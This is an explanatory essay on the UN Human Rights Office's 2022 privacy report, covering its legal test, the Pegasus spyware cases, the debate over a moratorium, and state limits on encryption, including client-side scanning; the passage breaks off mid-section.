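# The UN Human Rights Office's 2022 report on spyware, encryption and surveillance of public spaces

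## What the report is and how it built on the 2021 report on AI

The Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), or UN Human Rights Office, is the part of the UN Secretariat that monitors human rights and advises governments on them. In August 2022 it issued *The right to privacy in the digital age*, a report to the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states that meets in Geneva. The report covers government hacking of phones and computers, legal limits on encryption, and the monitoring of public spaces, both in the street and on social media. OHCHR has used the same title several times, so the UN number, A/HRC/51/17, is the surest way to identify this report. It is seventeen pages long and ends with fourteen recommendations, eight general and six on particular subjects.

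### Mandate, evidence and legal weight

The UN Human Rights Council commissioned the report on 7 October 2021 in resolution 48/4 (in French, *Droit à la vie privée à l’ère du numérique*, 2021). It wanted the report to describe recent trends and challenges and to clarify the principles, safeguards and best practices that apply to them.

OHCHR then invited outside submissions. Privacy International (2022), a London campaign group, supplied information on government hacking and attempts to limit encryption. Elizabeth Farries of the Centre for Digital Policy, in Ireland, and Olga Cronin of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wrote a submission with members of INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations. The Centre for Digital Policy's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights’ report on the right to privacy* (2022) lists passages in the OHCHR report that drew on this submission,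 including a warning that authorities increasingly merge camera footage with social media data. The OHCHR report's footnote to that warning cites INCLO.

The 2022 report's footnotes credit six contributors by name, none of them a government. OHCHR's 2021 report on artificial intelligence, *The right to privacy in the digital age*, credited Germany, Austria, Poland and the European Union alongside campaigners. Governments appear in the 2022 report mostly through their laws, their courts and the letters that UN experts sent them, and few of its sources argue for surveillance.

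The report is dated 4 August 2022, but according to a note on its first page, it was published after the standard publication date. Digital Watch's *UN OHCHR releases 2022 ‘Right to Privacy in the Digital Age’ Report* also dates the release to August. The Centre for Digital Policy announced the report as new on 15 September, the day before the Council debated it, so some of the contributors probably saw it only then.

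The report's recommendations do not bind states. General Assembly resolution 48/141, which created the post of High Commissioner in 1993 and is still the basis for OHCHR's activity reports (OHCHR, 2025), authorizes the High Commissioner to make recommendations but not law. The binding rules are in treaties, above all the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, and apply only to states that have joined them. A government can therefore decline OHCHR's recommendation to halt the sale of hacking tools. But OHCHR's statement that surveillance must be necessary and proportionate restates a treaty duty, as UN bodies and courts have interpreted it, so a government that disagrees has to argue about what the Covenant requires.

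The 2022 report was the fourth under its title. The first, which the General Assembly requested, was published in 2014 and covered mass surveillance and the interception of communications. It found that many states lacked adequate laws and enforcement, according to UN News' *UN rights official cites ‘clear need’ for vigilance on issue of privacy* (2014). In the second, in 2018, the High Commissioner set out minimum standards for data protection laws and for secret surveillance. A separate 2020 report on peaceful assemblies discussed facial recognition at protests and called for a moratorium on export licences for surveillance technology. The third report in the series, on AI, followed in 2021.

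### The legal test

Article 17 of the Covenant forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence, and entitles everyone to legal protection against it. The article does not mention necessity or proportionality, but OHCHR explained in 2021 how lawyers derive both requirements from it. Interference is "unlawful" unless it is based on a law that conforms to the Covenant and specifies in detail when officials may interfere. Interference that has a legal basis can still be "arbitrary" if it is unreasonable in the circumstances. The Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the Covenant, adopted that reading in 1988. In *Toonen v. Australia*, a 1994 case about a Tasmanian law against gay sex, the Committee added that, to be reasonable, interference must be necessary in the circumstances and proportional to its end.

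Under the test of legality, necessity and proportionality, an interference with privacy must rest on law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it. Necessity requires the state to use a less invasive measure if one would work equally well.

OHCHR considers it disproportionate for a law to make every telephone company store records of its customers' communications in case the police need them. The statute supplies the legal basis and fighting crime is a legitimate aim, but the retention covers everybody, whether or not anything connects them with a crime. The Office cites the Court of Justice of the European Union, which reached the same conclusion in its *Digital Rights Ireland* judgment.

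A restriction must also not impair the "essence" of the right, however serious the threat it addresses. OHCHR takes this term from the Human Rights Committee's general comment No. 31 of 2004, and neither body defines it. The most concrete example in the 2021 report is the *Schrems* case, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union found that laws giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromise the essence of respect for private life. In 2022, OHCHR suggested that spyware such as Pegasus might also impair the essence of the right to privacy.

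The difference between a ban and a moratorium also follows from the test. If no safeguard could make a technology pass the test, the consistent response is to prohibit it. OHCHR's examples in 2021 were government social scoring of individuals and AI systems that sort people on discriminatory grounds. A moratorium suspends sale or use until stated conditions are met. The Office proposed this for technology that might still pass, arguing that states need time to assess and address the risks. If the conditions are never met, a moratorium lasts as long as a ban, so it matters a great deal who decides whether they have been met.

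One difficulty for any such test is function creep, the use of a surveillance system for purposes other than its original one. For example, a city may install cameras to measure traffic, and the police may later use them to follow individuals. The 2021 report used the term only in a passage on employers who collect data about their staff for one purpose and use it for another. In 2022 OHCHR applied it to states, including cases where the government changes but the cameras and databases stay in place. A system that is proportionate for its declared purpose when a parliament approves it can therefore later be used for a different purpose without any new equipment.

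### The 2021 report on AI

The Council had asked for the AI report in 2019, and after a postponement it appeared on 13 September 2021. Its argument starts with the large datasets that AI systems typically need, which give companies and governments a reason to collect more data. The systems can also be used to infer things that people never disclosed, such as their health or political leanings. Their outputs are probabilities, sometimes based on faulty or biased records, and even a small error rate affects many people when a system is used at scale. Those people have trouble contesting the results because many systems are opaque.

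OHCHR examined these problems in policing and border control, public services, employment, and the ranking and removal of content online. One of its clearest examples was a Dutch welfare-fraud system that a court stopped. The system had let authorities combine data on employment, housing, education, benefits and health insurance, and they had used it in low-income and minority neighbourhoods. OHCHR proposed stricter laws where the risk to human rights is higher, up to outright prohibition.

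### What OHCHR kept and what it dropped

The 2022 report repeated much of this eleven months later, with "AI systems" changed to "surveillance systems". The table shows the two reports' general recommendations side by side, by paragraph number.

| Subject | 2021 | 2022 | What OHCHR changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal test for any interference | 59(b) | 56(a) | Extended it from AI to hacking, encryption limits and public surveillance; added non-discrimination |
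| Data privacy laws with independent enforcement | 59(e) | 56(d) | Added that the authorities need good resources |
| Effective remedies for victims | 59(g) | 56(h) | Replaced AI with surveillance systems |
| Public-private partnerships | 59(j) | 57(f) | Asked for human rights standards in place of transparency and independent oversight |
| Human rights due diligence, with regular impact assessments | 60(a) | 56(b) | Addressed states only |
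| Transparency | 60(b) | 56(e) | Dropped external audits; added regular data on whether the systems work |
| Participation in decisions | 60(c) | 56(f) | Added public debate |
| Cumulative effects of separate measures | 39 | 56(c) | Turned a point of analysis into a recommendation; added abuse, function creep and political change |

The last row is the most useful addition, because governments usually propose surveillance powers one at a time, and each can look modest. In 2021 OHCHR observed that a state should take stock of what it can already do before it buys a new AI surveillance tool. In 2022 it recommended that states judge a new system within "the entire legal and technological environment" around it. For example, a face-matching tool can identify far more people in a country whose identity system already holds every adult's face than in one with no central photo database.

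All fourteen recommendations in the 2022 report are addressed to states. In 2021, OHCHR made ten recommendations to states, four to states and businesses together, and four to businesses alone. The change follows from the Office's decision to limit the 2022 report to the role of states in protecting privacy, but the result is odd because the report discusses so many companies. They include NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, and Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition tool from photographs scraped off the internet. The 2022 recommendations apply to these companies only indirectly, through what governments license, buy or suspend.

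The 2022 report also omits the 2021 report's call to "expressly ban" AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. The same sentence in 2021 asked for moratoriums on high-risk AI systems. OHCHR kept that request but applied it to surveillance systems, naming hacking tools and biometric identification in public places. It gave no reason for leaving out the ban. The omission makes sense for hacking, which OHCHR accepts as a last resort against serious crimes and threats to national security. It is harder to justify for facial recognition used for ethnic profiling, which the 2022 report also describes and which, by the Office's own 2021 argument, should be banned. The omission may matter less than it seems to, because any measure that fails the legal test is already unlawful. But with a ban, a legislature rules out the practice in advance, so nobody has to win a case about it.

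The 2022 report also omits two of the 2021 report's recommendations on explainability. In the first, the Office had asked states to ensure that people can get an adequate explanation of AI-supported decisions that significantly affect their rights. In the second, it had asked states and businesses to fund research towards that goal. Much of the 2022 report concerns tools whose targets do not know about them, and these people need to know that a system exists before anyone can explain its output to them. But the report also discusses predictive policing and risk scores, where the first recommendation would have been relevant.

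### The debate in the Council

Peggy Hicks, a director at OHCHR, presented the report on 16 September 2022. Thirty-two states spoke that morning, including Finland and Brazil on behalf of groups, along with the European Union and two UN agencies, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Interactive Dialogues on the Right to Development* (2022). China, Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Venezuela and Pakistan were among the speakers. UN Geneva summarised the speeches in three paragraphs without naming any speakers, so the supporters are easier to identify than the critics.

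Several European governments published their statements on the report. In Ireland's *Interactive Dialogue on the report of OHCHR on the right to privacy* (2022), the delegate thanked the High Commissioner for a report that "paints a worrying picture" and accepted that many states abuse hacking tools. The Dutch ambassador voiced similar concern in the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Human Rights Council 51st session* (2022). In the Nordic-Baltic States' *Interactive dialogue on OHCHR report on privacy* (2022), eight countries asked for up-to-date safeguards and more collaboration with academics and technologists. Switzerland's *Dialogue interactif sur le rapport du HCDH sur la vie privée* (2022) contrasted the enormous benefits of digital technology with the added capacity it gives states and others.

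India's delegate was less enthusiastic, only taking note of the report in the Permanent Mission of India, Geneva's *Statement by India under Agenda Item 3* (2022). The delegate then praised the country's Information Technology Rules, amended in 2021, as a protection for personal data. OHCHR had cited what appear to be the same rules as an example of general monitoring duties that could push providers to abandon strong encryption. The delegate did not respond to that criticism.

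One speaker, whom UN Geneva's summary does not identify, condemned the report outright. In the summary's paraphrase, the speaker objected that online security is a matter for states and not for private companies, which could undermine ethical and cultural values and suppress dissent. The objection does not fit the report well, because OHCHR addressed all its recommendations to states. It makes more sense as a complaint about the power of technology companies, or about anyone who would let encrypted services determine what the police can see.

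Civil society was less visible in the debate than in the drafting. Eight non-governmental organisations spoke in the morning, including the free-expression group Article 19, and two more spoke in the afternoon. Privacy International reports that it also took part, but it is not on either list of speakers. Hicks closed the debate by repeating the call for a moratorium on surveillance technologies and discouraging the scanning of messages on users' own devices, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur* (2022). Neither summary records a delegation endorsing the moratorium, though some speakers said that states should hack only in very specific and limited cases.

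### What later UN texts took up

The Council returned to the subject on 12 October 2023 with resolution 54/21, *Right to privacy in the digital age* (2023). The resolution repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from OHCHR's 2022 report saying that remote biometric surveillance raises "serious concerns" about its proportionality, given how intrusive it is and how many people it affects. The Council added a mention of facial recognition. The report's next sentence leads to the moratorium, but the resolution moves on to another subject.

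The UN Human Rights Council's resolution called on states to regulate the sale, transfer, use and export of surveillance technologies, but not to halt spyware sales. It also acknowledged that some applications of new technology "may not be compatible with international human rights law", but did not call for a ban on them, as the 2021 report had. The resolution restored much of what OHCHR had left out in 2022, with eleven recommendations to businesses, including one on explainable algorithms. The Council adopted it without a vote. That method favours wording every member can accept, and a halt to spyware sales would have been hard to accept for members that buy spyware or host its sellers.

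The UN General Assembly's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2024), resolution 79/175 of 17 December 2024, borrowed even more freely from OHCHR. It noted the 2021 and 2022 reports "with interest" and copied the 2022 report's list of technologies to watch (blockchain, virtual reality and neurotechnology). It also reused OHCHR's remark that technology can "strengthen justice and boost productivity". It repeated the sentence on biometric surveillance too, but limited the serious concerns about proportionality to cases where states use such systems "without proper and specific safeguards". OHCHR and the Council had applied those concerns to the systems themselves.

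Neither resolution uses the word "moratorium", but the Assembly's comes closer to the idea. It encourages states and others to "refrain from or cease" using AI applications that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks, "unless and until" adequate safeguards exist. This merges the two parts of the 2021 recommendation and softens the verbs. The merger is slightly illogical, because safeguards will not bring an application into compliance if it can never comply. The passage covers the use of AI applications but not their sale, and it does not apply to hacking tools that involve no AI.

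The Council requested OHCHR's next report in the series in resolution 54/21. It was due in 2024, but the Office postponed it for a year because the UN was short of cash. OHCHR's *El derecho a la privacidad en la era digital* (2025), the Spanish version, deals with discrimination and the unequal enjoyment of privacy. It restates the legal test in one sentence and refers readers to the 2020, 2021 and 2022 reports for detailed analysis of biometric recognition. In their *Interactive Dialogue with the OHCHR on the right to privacy* (2025), the Nordic and Baltic states again thanked the Office and called the risks of data collection political as well as technical.

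Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, presented a separate report on 11 March 2026 about the collection of personal data across borders. She found significant gaps in existing rules, according to CADE Project's *UN privacy expert warns of legal gaps in global collection* (2026). The General Assembly put privacy on the agenda of its eighty-first session, which opened in September 2026.

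## Pegasus and the call to suspend the sale and use of spyware

Pegasus is spyware, software that secretly gives an outsider access to a phone or computer. The Israeli company NSO Group makes it and sells it to government agencies. In July 2021 Forbidden Stories, a consortium of investigative journalists, and Amnesty International published evidence that governments had used Pegasus against journalists, activists and politicians. The Human Rights Council commissioned OHCHR's report less than three months later, and Pegasus is the report's main example of state hacking.

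### What the operator can do

Many hacking tools work only if the phone's owner clicks a link or opens an attachment. Pegasus can get in through a zero-click attack, which needs no action by the owner, so being careful is little protection. The operator can then read messages and emails, copy photos, track the phone's location and switch on its camera and microphone. Encrypted messaging does not help, because the operator reads the messages on the phone, where they are decrypted. Experts from Poland's Internal Security Agency later examined the system that the Polish government had bought and confirmed that it took a wide range of data without the user's knowledge or consent, according to *Opinie biegłych ABW dotyczące bezpieczeństwa i funkcjonowania systemu Pegasus*, a notice from the Polish national prosecutor's office (Prokuratura Krajowa).

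OHCHR argued that such access threatens more than privacy. A phone holds unsent drafts and years of searches, which can reveal what its owner thinks as well as says. Freedom of thought is legally an absolute right, so no aim justifies interfering with it. The argument has a weakness, because police with a warrant have long been able to read a suspect's diary, and few lawyers would call that a violation of freedom of thought. OHCHR relies mostly on the scale of the intrusion to explain why spyware is different.

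Spyware endangers fair trials because an intruder who controls a device may be able to add, alter or delete files, and so forge the evidence that the police later find. OHCHR cites allegations of this from India, although the attackers there used cheap, widely available software, not Pegasus. Journalists lose sources who fear that a reporter's phone is infected, even if it isn't. Spyware also exposes bystanders, including everyone who writes to the target and anyone in the room when the operator turns on the microphone.

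Spyware also puts people with no connection to the target at risk, because it works through security flaws. A government that wants to keep using a flaw has a reason not to tell the manufacturer, and criminals can use the flaw too until it is fixed. Between December 2025 and January 2026, a student activist in Serbia was the victim of a zero-click attack that used such a flaw. Apple's updates have since disabled the attack, a researcher told Starks (2026) in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*. Until then, other iPhones with the same software were presumably vulnerable to it.

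OHCHR's evidence is weaker for its statement that hacking has reportedly led to arrests and torture. The footnote cites an article about a tortured dissident whose phone the authorities searched with Cellebrite software. Police use this software on phones they already hold, so the case is weak evidence that remote hacking leads to arrest.

### How many people were targets

The best-known figures in the report come from a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. Reporters identified the owners of some of the numbers, including at least 189 journalists, 85 human rights defenders and more than 600 politicians and government officials. OHCHR wrote that these people "were affected as targets", which the list alone cannot establish. A number on the list suggests that an NSO customer was interested in that person, but only an examination of the phone can show an attack.

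Amnesty's Security Lab examined 67 phones in 2021 and found successful infections on 23 and signs of attempted infection on another 14. Tests on the remaining 30 were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone. More than half of the phones showed traces of Pegasus, which is strong evidence that the list was connected to it. We can't infer from these results how many of the other numbers belonged to victims, because the lab did not choose the phones at random.

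NSO denied that the list was of Pegasus targets and called the reporting uncorroborated. Its chief executive at the time, Shalev Hulio, said that each customer averaged about a hundred targets a year and that the total over the company's whole history would not reach 50,000. Less than a year later, in June 2022, NSO told a committee of the European Parliament that its customers targeted 12,000 to 13,000 people annually. At that rate, the total would pass 50,000 in about four years, so the list was not too long to be plausible, though this does not authenticate it.

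NSO has reported selling to 60 government agencies in 45 countries. Researchers cited by OHCHR counted at least 65 governments that had acquired commercial spyware from NSO or other companies, so suspending sales of Pegasus alone would leave much of the market unaffected.

### From strict conditions to a moratorium

OHCHR applied its usual legal test to spyware. It first observed that many states have no clear, precise and public law on hacking, and that some rely on statutes older than the technology. It accepted that other states have frameworks that would comply with human rights law.

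Surveillance must also have a legitimate aim. National security and public order can justify intrusive surveillance, but political and business reasons never can, and OHCHR thought these reasons often explain the hacking of journalists and human rights defenders. Much of the abuse therefore fails this requirement, and there is no need to weigh its harms against its benefits.

Even with a legitimate aim, the harm to the target and to other people leaves few situations in which spyware is proportionate. Here OHCHR cites a 2008 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which restricted secret searches of computers to concrete dangers to especially important interests, such as life. Recommendation 57(a) turns the reasoning into conditions for hacking personal devices:

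- The authorities use it only as a last resort.
- They use it only to prevent or investigate a specific serious crime, or a specific act amounting to a serious threat to national security.
- They target it narrowly at the person suspected.
- A judicial body approves it in advance.
- An independent body oversees it strictly.

In its analysis, OHCHR also asked for strict limits on duration and for the authorities to collect only relevant data. Recommendation 57(a) omits both requirements. The limit to relevant data would be the hardest for Pegasus to meet because, according to OHCHR, the spyware gives "complete and unrestricted access" to the phone.

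In recommendation 56(g), OHCHR then asks states to suspend the sale and use of hacking tools until adequate safeguards are in place. The two recommendations are consistent if the halt comes first and the narrow permission later. But OHCHR did not say whose safeguards count. If each state can end its own moratorium, a government with a good hacking law could carry on immediately, and the recommendation would mainly affect the states least likely to follow it. If the halt lasts until a worldwide regime exists, police in well-regulated countries would have to give up a lawful power because of abuses elsewhere. OHCHR's phrase "a human rights-based safeguards regime" fits the second reading better, but the report does not say who would decide when the regime is good enough.

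The safeguards must include export controls as well as domestic law. Under recommendation 57(e), an exporting state should require a transparent human rights impact assessment before a sale. The assessment would cover what the product can do and whether the buyer's country respects human rights and the rule of law, enforces its surveillance laws and has independent oversight. This would shift part of the decision to the exporting state, because the buyer has an incentive to declare its own safeguards adequate.

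But the exporting state has its own interests. Smalley (2026) reports in *NSO Group had ‘full access’ to data collected through spyware* that Israel has a veto over NSO's customers and has used access to Pegasus as a diplomatic tool. Smalley also reports that Israeli officials pressed NSO to resume work for Saudi Arabia after the company paused the contract over the murder of journalist Jamal Khashoggi. An export licence from a government in that position is weak evidence that the buyer can be trusted. OHCHR's demand for transparency is therefore important, because it would at least let outsiders challenge a bad assessment.

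### EncroChat and the case for police hacking

The best argument for letting police hack is that they cannot otherwise reach some serious criminals. EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging, and ordinary interception would have produced only scrambled data. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators got into the company's servers and collected information about more than 32,000 phones in 121 countries. By June 2023, Europol had counted 6,558 arrests worldwide and nearly 900 million euros in seized or frozen criminal funds. This kind of hacking also leaves everyone else's encryption intact, unlike a mandatory back door.

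OHCHR mentions EncroChat only in a footnote, as an example of an attack on a service provider, and limits its discussion to the hacking of personal devices. That distinction is doubtful for EncroChat because, as the English Court of Appeal described in 2021, French investigators placed an implant on the handsets themselves that copied the messages stored there.

The operation does well against recommendation 57(a) on several points. A French court authorised it, the crimes included large-scale drug trafficking, and less intrusive methods had little prospect of working. But it was not narrowly targeted at known suspects, because the investigators took data from every phone they could reach and identified many of the users afterwards. The German decision that OHCHR took its figures from still allowed courts to use the evidence in serious cases.

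Applied strictly, OHCHR's conditions would have ruled out the EncroChat operation, one of the most productive police hacks on record, a problem the report never discusses. Supporters of the operation can argue that buying an expensive phone from a supplier popular with criminals is grounds for suspicion in itself. But a government hostile to protesters could say the same about any encrypted app that protesters favour. EncroChat is a good argument for some police hacking, but a much weaker one for the use of Pegasus by an agency that chooses its targets in secret.

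### The case for a ban

Others think OHCHR asked for too little. In a February 2022 paper, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, argued for a ban on developing or deploying spyware with the capabilities of Pegasus in the EU. OHCHR cites the paper to say that Pegasus may impair the essence of privacy, but does not mention the ban. If Pegasus does impair the essence of privacy, a ban follows from OHCHR's own test.

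Since 2023, Amnesty has made a more practical argument for a permanent ban on highly invasive spyware that cannot be independently audited or limited in its functions. Evidence from Poland strengthens this argument. *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to investigators, the Polish anti-corruption bureau that ran Pegasus never fully controlled it. NSO kept exclusive control of the server that infected phones, and the bureau lacked the passwords to many administrator accounts, so it could not fully check how the system worked. A court or oversight body relying on the bureau for information would have known even less.

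The same experts found that data left Poland through servers under NSO's control, so the company was technically able to see it. Polish prosecutors acknowledged in October 2026 that they had no evidence that NSO had looked at material from specific operations. Prime Minister Donald Tusk went further and said that NSO had "full access", which NSO has long denied. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reports that an NSO spokesperson said in 2024 that only the company's clients operate the system and that its employees cannot see the intelligence. Tusk is not neutral, since he says that the previous government spied on him and his family, but the finding about who controlled the servers does not depend on his claim. Amnesty told Starks that NSO's internal documents also show that the company runs the infrastructure that delivers the spyware.

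A ban on products like Pegasus would not stop states from using other tools. In Serbia, Amnesty found a new version of the NoviSpy spyware on two devices, one of which the police had taken from a student during questioning. But an agency that must have a phone in hand to infect it can reach far fewer people than one with a zero-click attack, and the owner knows that the police had the phone.

Many campaigners have settled for a moratorium. The digital rights group Access Now launched the *Geneva Declaration* with the Government of Catalonia on 29 September 2022, during the session in which the Council debated OHCHR's report. The declaration calls for a halt to the sale, use and servicing of spyware until rigorous safeguards exist. If customers depend on NSO's servers, ending support would disable Pegasus for existing buyers, whereas a halt to sales would only stop new ones.

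### The rector's phone

Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, has supported the student protests that began in Serbia in November 2024, after a station canopy collapsed and killed 16 people. On 19 October 2026, six days before a national election, the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab reported "with high confidence" in *Targeting Democracy* (2026) that someone had hacked his phone with Pegasus that year. The Citizen Lab made the finding with the Serbian SHARE Foundation. The attack was zero-click, according to Mašina's *Rektor Đokić i Tužilaštvo na meti špijunskog softvera* (2026).

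It is less certain who was responsible. Smalley (2026), in *Two more Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, researchers say*, states as fact that the Serbian authorities have used Pegasus against opponents. But investigators can rarely tell from a phone which customer infected it. The authorities did not immediately comment on the rector's case and have denied earlier attacks, according to ABC News' *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026). Applying OHCHR's conditions therefore requires assuming that a Serbian agency was responsible.

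OHCHR requires a specific serious crime or threat to justify the use of spyware. Police raided Đokić's offices in March 2026 and cited an investigation into a student's death. The death could be a serious crime, but the news reports do not describe him as a suspect. Aleksandar Vučić, Serbia's president until shortly before the election, has repeatedly said that foreigners organised the protests to destroy the country, without offering evidence. That general claim does not identify a specific act.

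The police seized computers and servers in the raid, so they had a less secret way to get evidence, which bears on whether the spyware was a last resort. The researchers have dated the infection only to the year 2026. If it came before the raid, the authorities had not yet tried the alternative, and if it came afterwards, they would need to explain why the seized machines were not enough.

**Narrow targeting.** A rector's phone contains conversations with students, staff and colleagues whom nobody suspects of anything. Đokić was also not the only target. SHARE had reported in September that attackers had targeted at least 14 people with spyware as local elections approached, including activists, a member of parliament and a local official. This pattern looks much more like surveillance of a political movement than an investigation of one suspect.

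The Serbian authorities have not produced a court order showing that a judge approved the hack in advance, and their general denials make it awkward to produce one now. If they did not hack the phone, no Serbian warrant covers the attack.

Mašina's *Špijuniranje rektora Đokića je napad na Univerzitet i slobodu građana* (2026) reports that Pobunjeni univerzitet ("rebel university"), a Serbian academic group, called for an urgent and independent investigation into the spying on Rector Đokić. The group wants to know who was responsible, whether they used state resources and whether anyone misused the data. That it had to ask suggests that no existing body was answering these questions in public.

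On the public evidence, a Serbian agency could not show that it had met any of the five conditions. If a foreign government hacked the phone, the hack would be no easier to justify legally, and Serbia would still have a duty under the Covenant to protect Đokić from it.

### What has happened since 2022

Courts have done more to restrain NSO than any moratorium has. WhatsApp sued the company over a 2019 attack on about 1,400 users. A federal judge in California found NSO liable in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million, nearly all of it punitive damages. The judge later reduced the punitive damages to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. The case is a limited remedy because the money goes to WhatsApp rather than to the people whose phones NSO's customers attacked.

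The United States has restricted spyware selectively. The Commerce Department put NSO on its trade blacklist in November 2021, citing evidence that foreign governments had used the company's product against journalists, activists and officials. The listing was still in force in October 2026, judging by AP's *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026). In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that threatens US security or that foreign governments have misused. The order still allowed agencies to use other products, and in 2025 the US immigration agency revived a contract with Paragon, an NSO competitor.

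In February 2024, Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks between governments, companies and campaigners about commercial hacking tools. The talks produced a code of practice for states in April 2025, which more than twenty governments supported. The code encourages oversight and responsible purchasing, much as OHCHR did, but it is voluntary and does not include a pause in spyware purchases.

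Many members of the European Parliament wanted its 2023 inquiry report on spyware to demand a moratorium, but conservative parties had the demand removed, according to *Pegasus scandal in Poland* (Monroy, 2026). *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Citizen Lab found that someone had infected the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek member of the inquiry committee, with Pegasus during the inquiry, in October 2022 and again in March 2023. The attacker is unknown, and the researchers have no indication that it was the Greek government. An email address linked to the attack had appeared in an earlier campaign against journalists across Europe, which suggests that NSO had authorised one customer to operate in several countries. This is a serious problem for export controls, because an assessment of the buyer's own country would miss the people it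 targets elsewhere.

Poland has gone furthest in holding officials responsible. Prosecutors say that the Law and Justice government used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The party maintains that the authorities used it only with court approval and against legitimate suspects, according to Notes From Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026). If so, at least one of OHCHR's conditions was formally met. But court approval is a weak safeguard if it rests on poor information. In June 2026 prosecutors charged one serving and two former anti-corruption officers with abuse of power and false certification, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Zarzuty dla trzech osób z CBA ws. Pegasusa* (2026).

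The former head of the national police faced charges in the same investigation in late November, according to WP Wiadomości's *Afera Pegasusa. Były komendant główny policji z zarzutami* (2026). By 1 December prosecutors had charged nine people and given 44 others the legal status of victims. A parliamentary inquiry had sent prosecutors eleven further notifications of suspected crimes. Two days later, Haberler's *Polonya'da Pegasus soruşturmasında Ziobro ve Swieczkowski'ye suçlama bekleniyor* (2026) reported that charges were also likely against Zbigniew Ziobro, a former justice minister, and Bogdan Święczkowski, the suspended president of the Constitutional Tribunal. Ziobro is in the United States, and Poland has asked for his extradition. All of this began only after the government changed following the 2023 election.

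## Client-side scanning and other limits on encryption

Spyware gets around encryption on individual phones. Governments have also tried to limit encryption by law for everyone who uses a service, and OHCHR's 2022 report covers those attempts in nine paragraphs.

### How end-to-end encryption works

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. In simplified form, each user's device creates a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the recipient's public key to scramble a message, but only the recipient's private key, which stays on their device, can unscramble it. The company that runs the service never has the private key, so it can't read the message or give the police a readable copy. It may still have metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when.

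OHCHR defends encryption by arguing that many other rights now depend on it. Journalists use it to protect sources, and women who face harassment online use it to keep their information private. In Ukraine, downloads of the encrypted messaging app Signal rose by more than 1,000 percent in the two months after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022.

### The restrictions OHCHR listed

| Restriction | What the state does | OHCHR's objection |
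|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids people to use or offer encryption, sometimes as a crime | Nobody in the country has a secure way to communicate |
| Licensing or registration | Requires official approval of encryption tools | The tools have to contain weaknesses that others can exploit |
| Back door | Makes providers build in a covert way around encryption | Criminals can use it too, and it may spread abroad in the same software |
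| Key escrow | Makes providers hand private keys to the government or a third party | Attackers can steal the stored keys |
| Traceability | Requires providers to be able to trace any message to its originator | Providers may have to weaken their encryption |
| General monitoring | Requires providers to look for illegal content across the whole service | Providers may have to give up end-to-end encryption or inspect messages before encrypting them |

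OHCHR considered most of these restrictions disproportionate because they often affect the whole population as well as suspects. Its objection to licensing is too broad. A state can use licences to keep strong encryption off the market, but requiring companies to register their products does not in itself weaken the encryption.

OHCHR gave four examples of general monitoring duties in a footnote, including the US EARN IT Act, which it wrongly said had been adopted in 2020. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in July 2020, which may explain the mistake, but Congress did not pass it, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2022 and 2023. The British and EU examples were still drafts in August 2022, so only India's rules were in force. The error barely affects OHCHR's argument that states were "imposing or considering" such duties, though most of its examples were of states considering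 them.

### How client-side scanning works

A provider that must monitor encrypted messages can do so by client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's own device before the device encrypts and sends it. OHCHR took much of its analysis from Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, a paper by fourteen computer scientists and security experts. They describe the process roughly as follows:

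1. A company chooses an algorithm that turns an image into a short fingerprint, called a perceptual hash. The fingerprint changes little or not at all if someone resizes the image.
2. A child-protection organisation returns a list of the fingerprints of known abuse images.
3. The company installs the list on users' devices through a software update.
4. Each device compares the user's images with the list.
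5. If an image matches, the company can run a second automated check, have an employee look at it and report it to the authorities.
6. Later updates add new fingerprints.

This method finds only copies of known images, sometimes slightly altered. To find new images, or adults who groom children in text messages, a company needs a machine-learning model that estimates whether the content is suspicious.

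Apple announced the first concrete design for client-side scanning in August 2021. It planned to check photos as they were uploaded to iCloud, so users could avoid the check by not backing up their photos. Apple would have reviewed an account only after about thirty matches. A separate feature would have looked for nudity in children's messages. OHCHR wrote that Apple had suspended both plans after strong criticism, but Apple had already released a revised version of the messages feature in December 2021. Only the photo scanning was still on hold, and Apple abandoned it in December 2022.

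The European Commission's proposal of May 2022 would have allowed authorities to order providers to detect grooming and both known and new child sexual abuse images. Providers could choose the technology, but the EU's data protection bodies concluded in July 2022 that a provider could not refuse an order by arguing that compliance was technically impossible. An encrypted service would therefore have had to scan users' devices or weaken its encryption.

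### Why governments want it

OHCHR accepted that widespread encryption creates "a dilemma for Governments" that have to protect vulnerable people from serious crime, but it said little about the crimes themselves. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson described them much more fully in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), two weeks before the date of OHCHR's report. Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Robinson held a senior post at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, but they wrote in their own names and not for the government.

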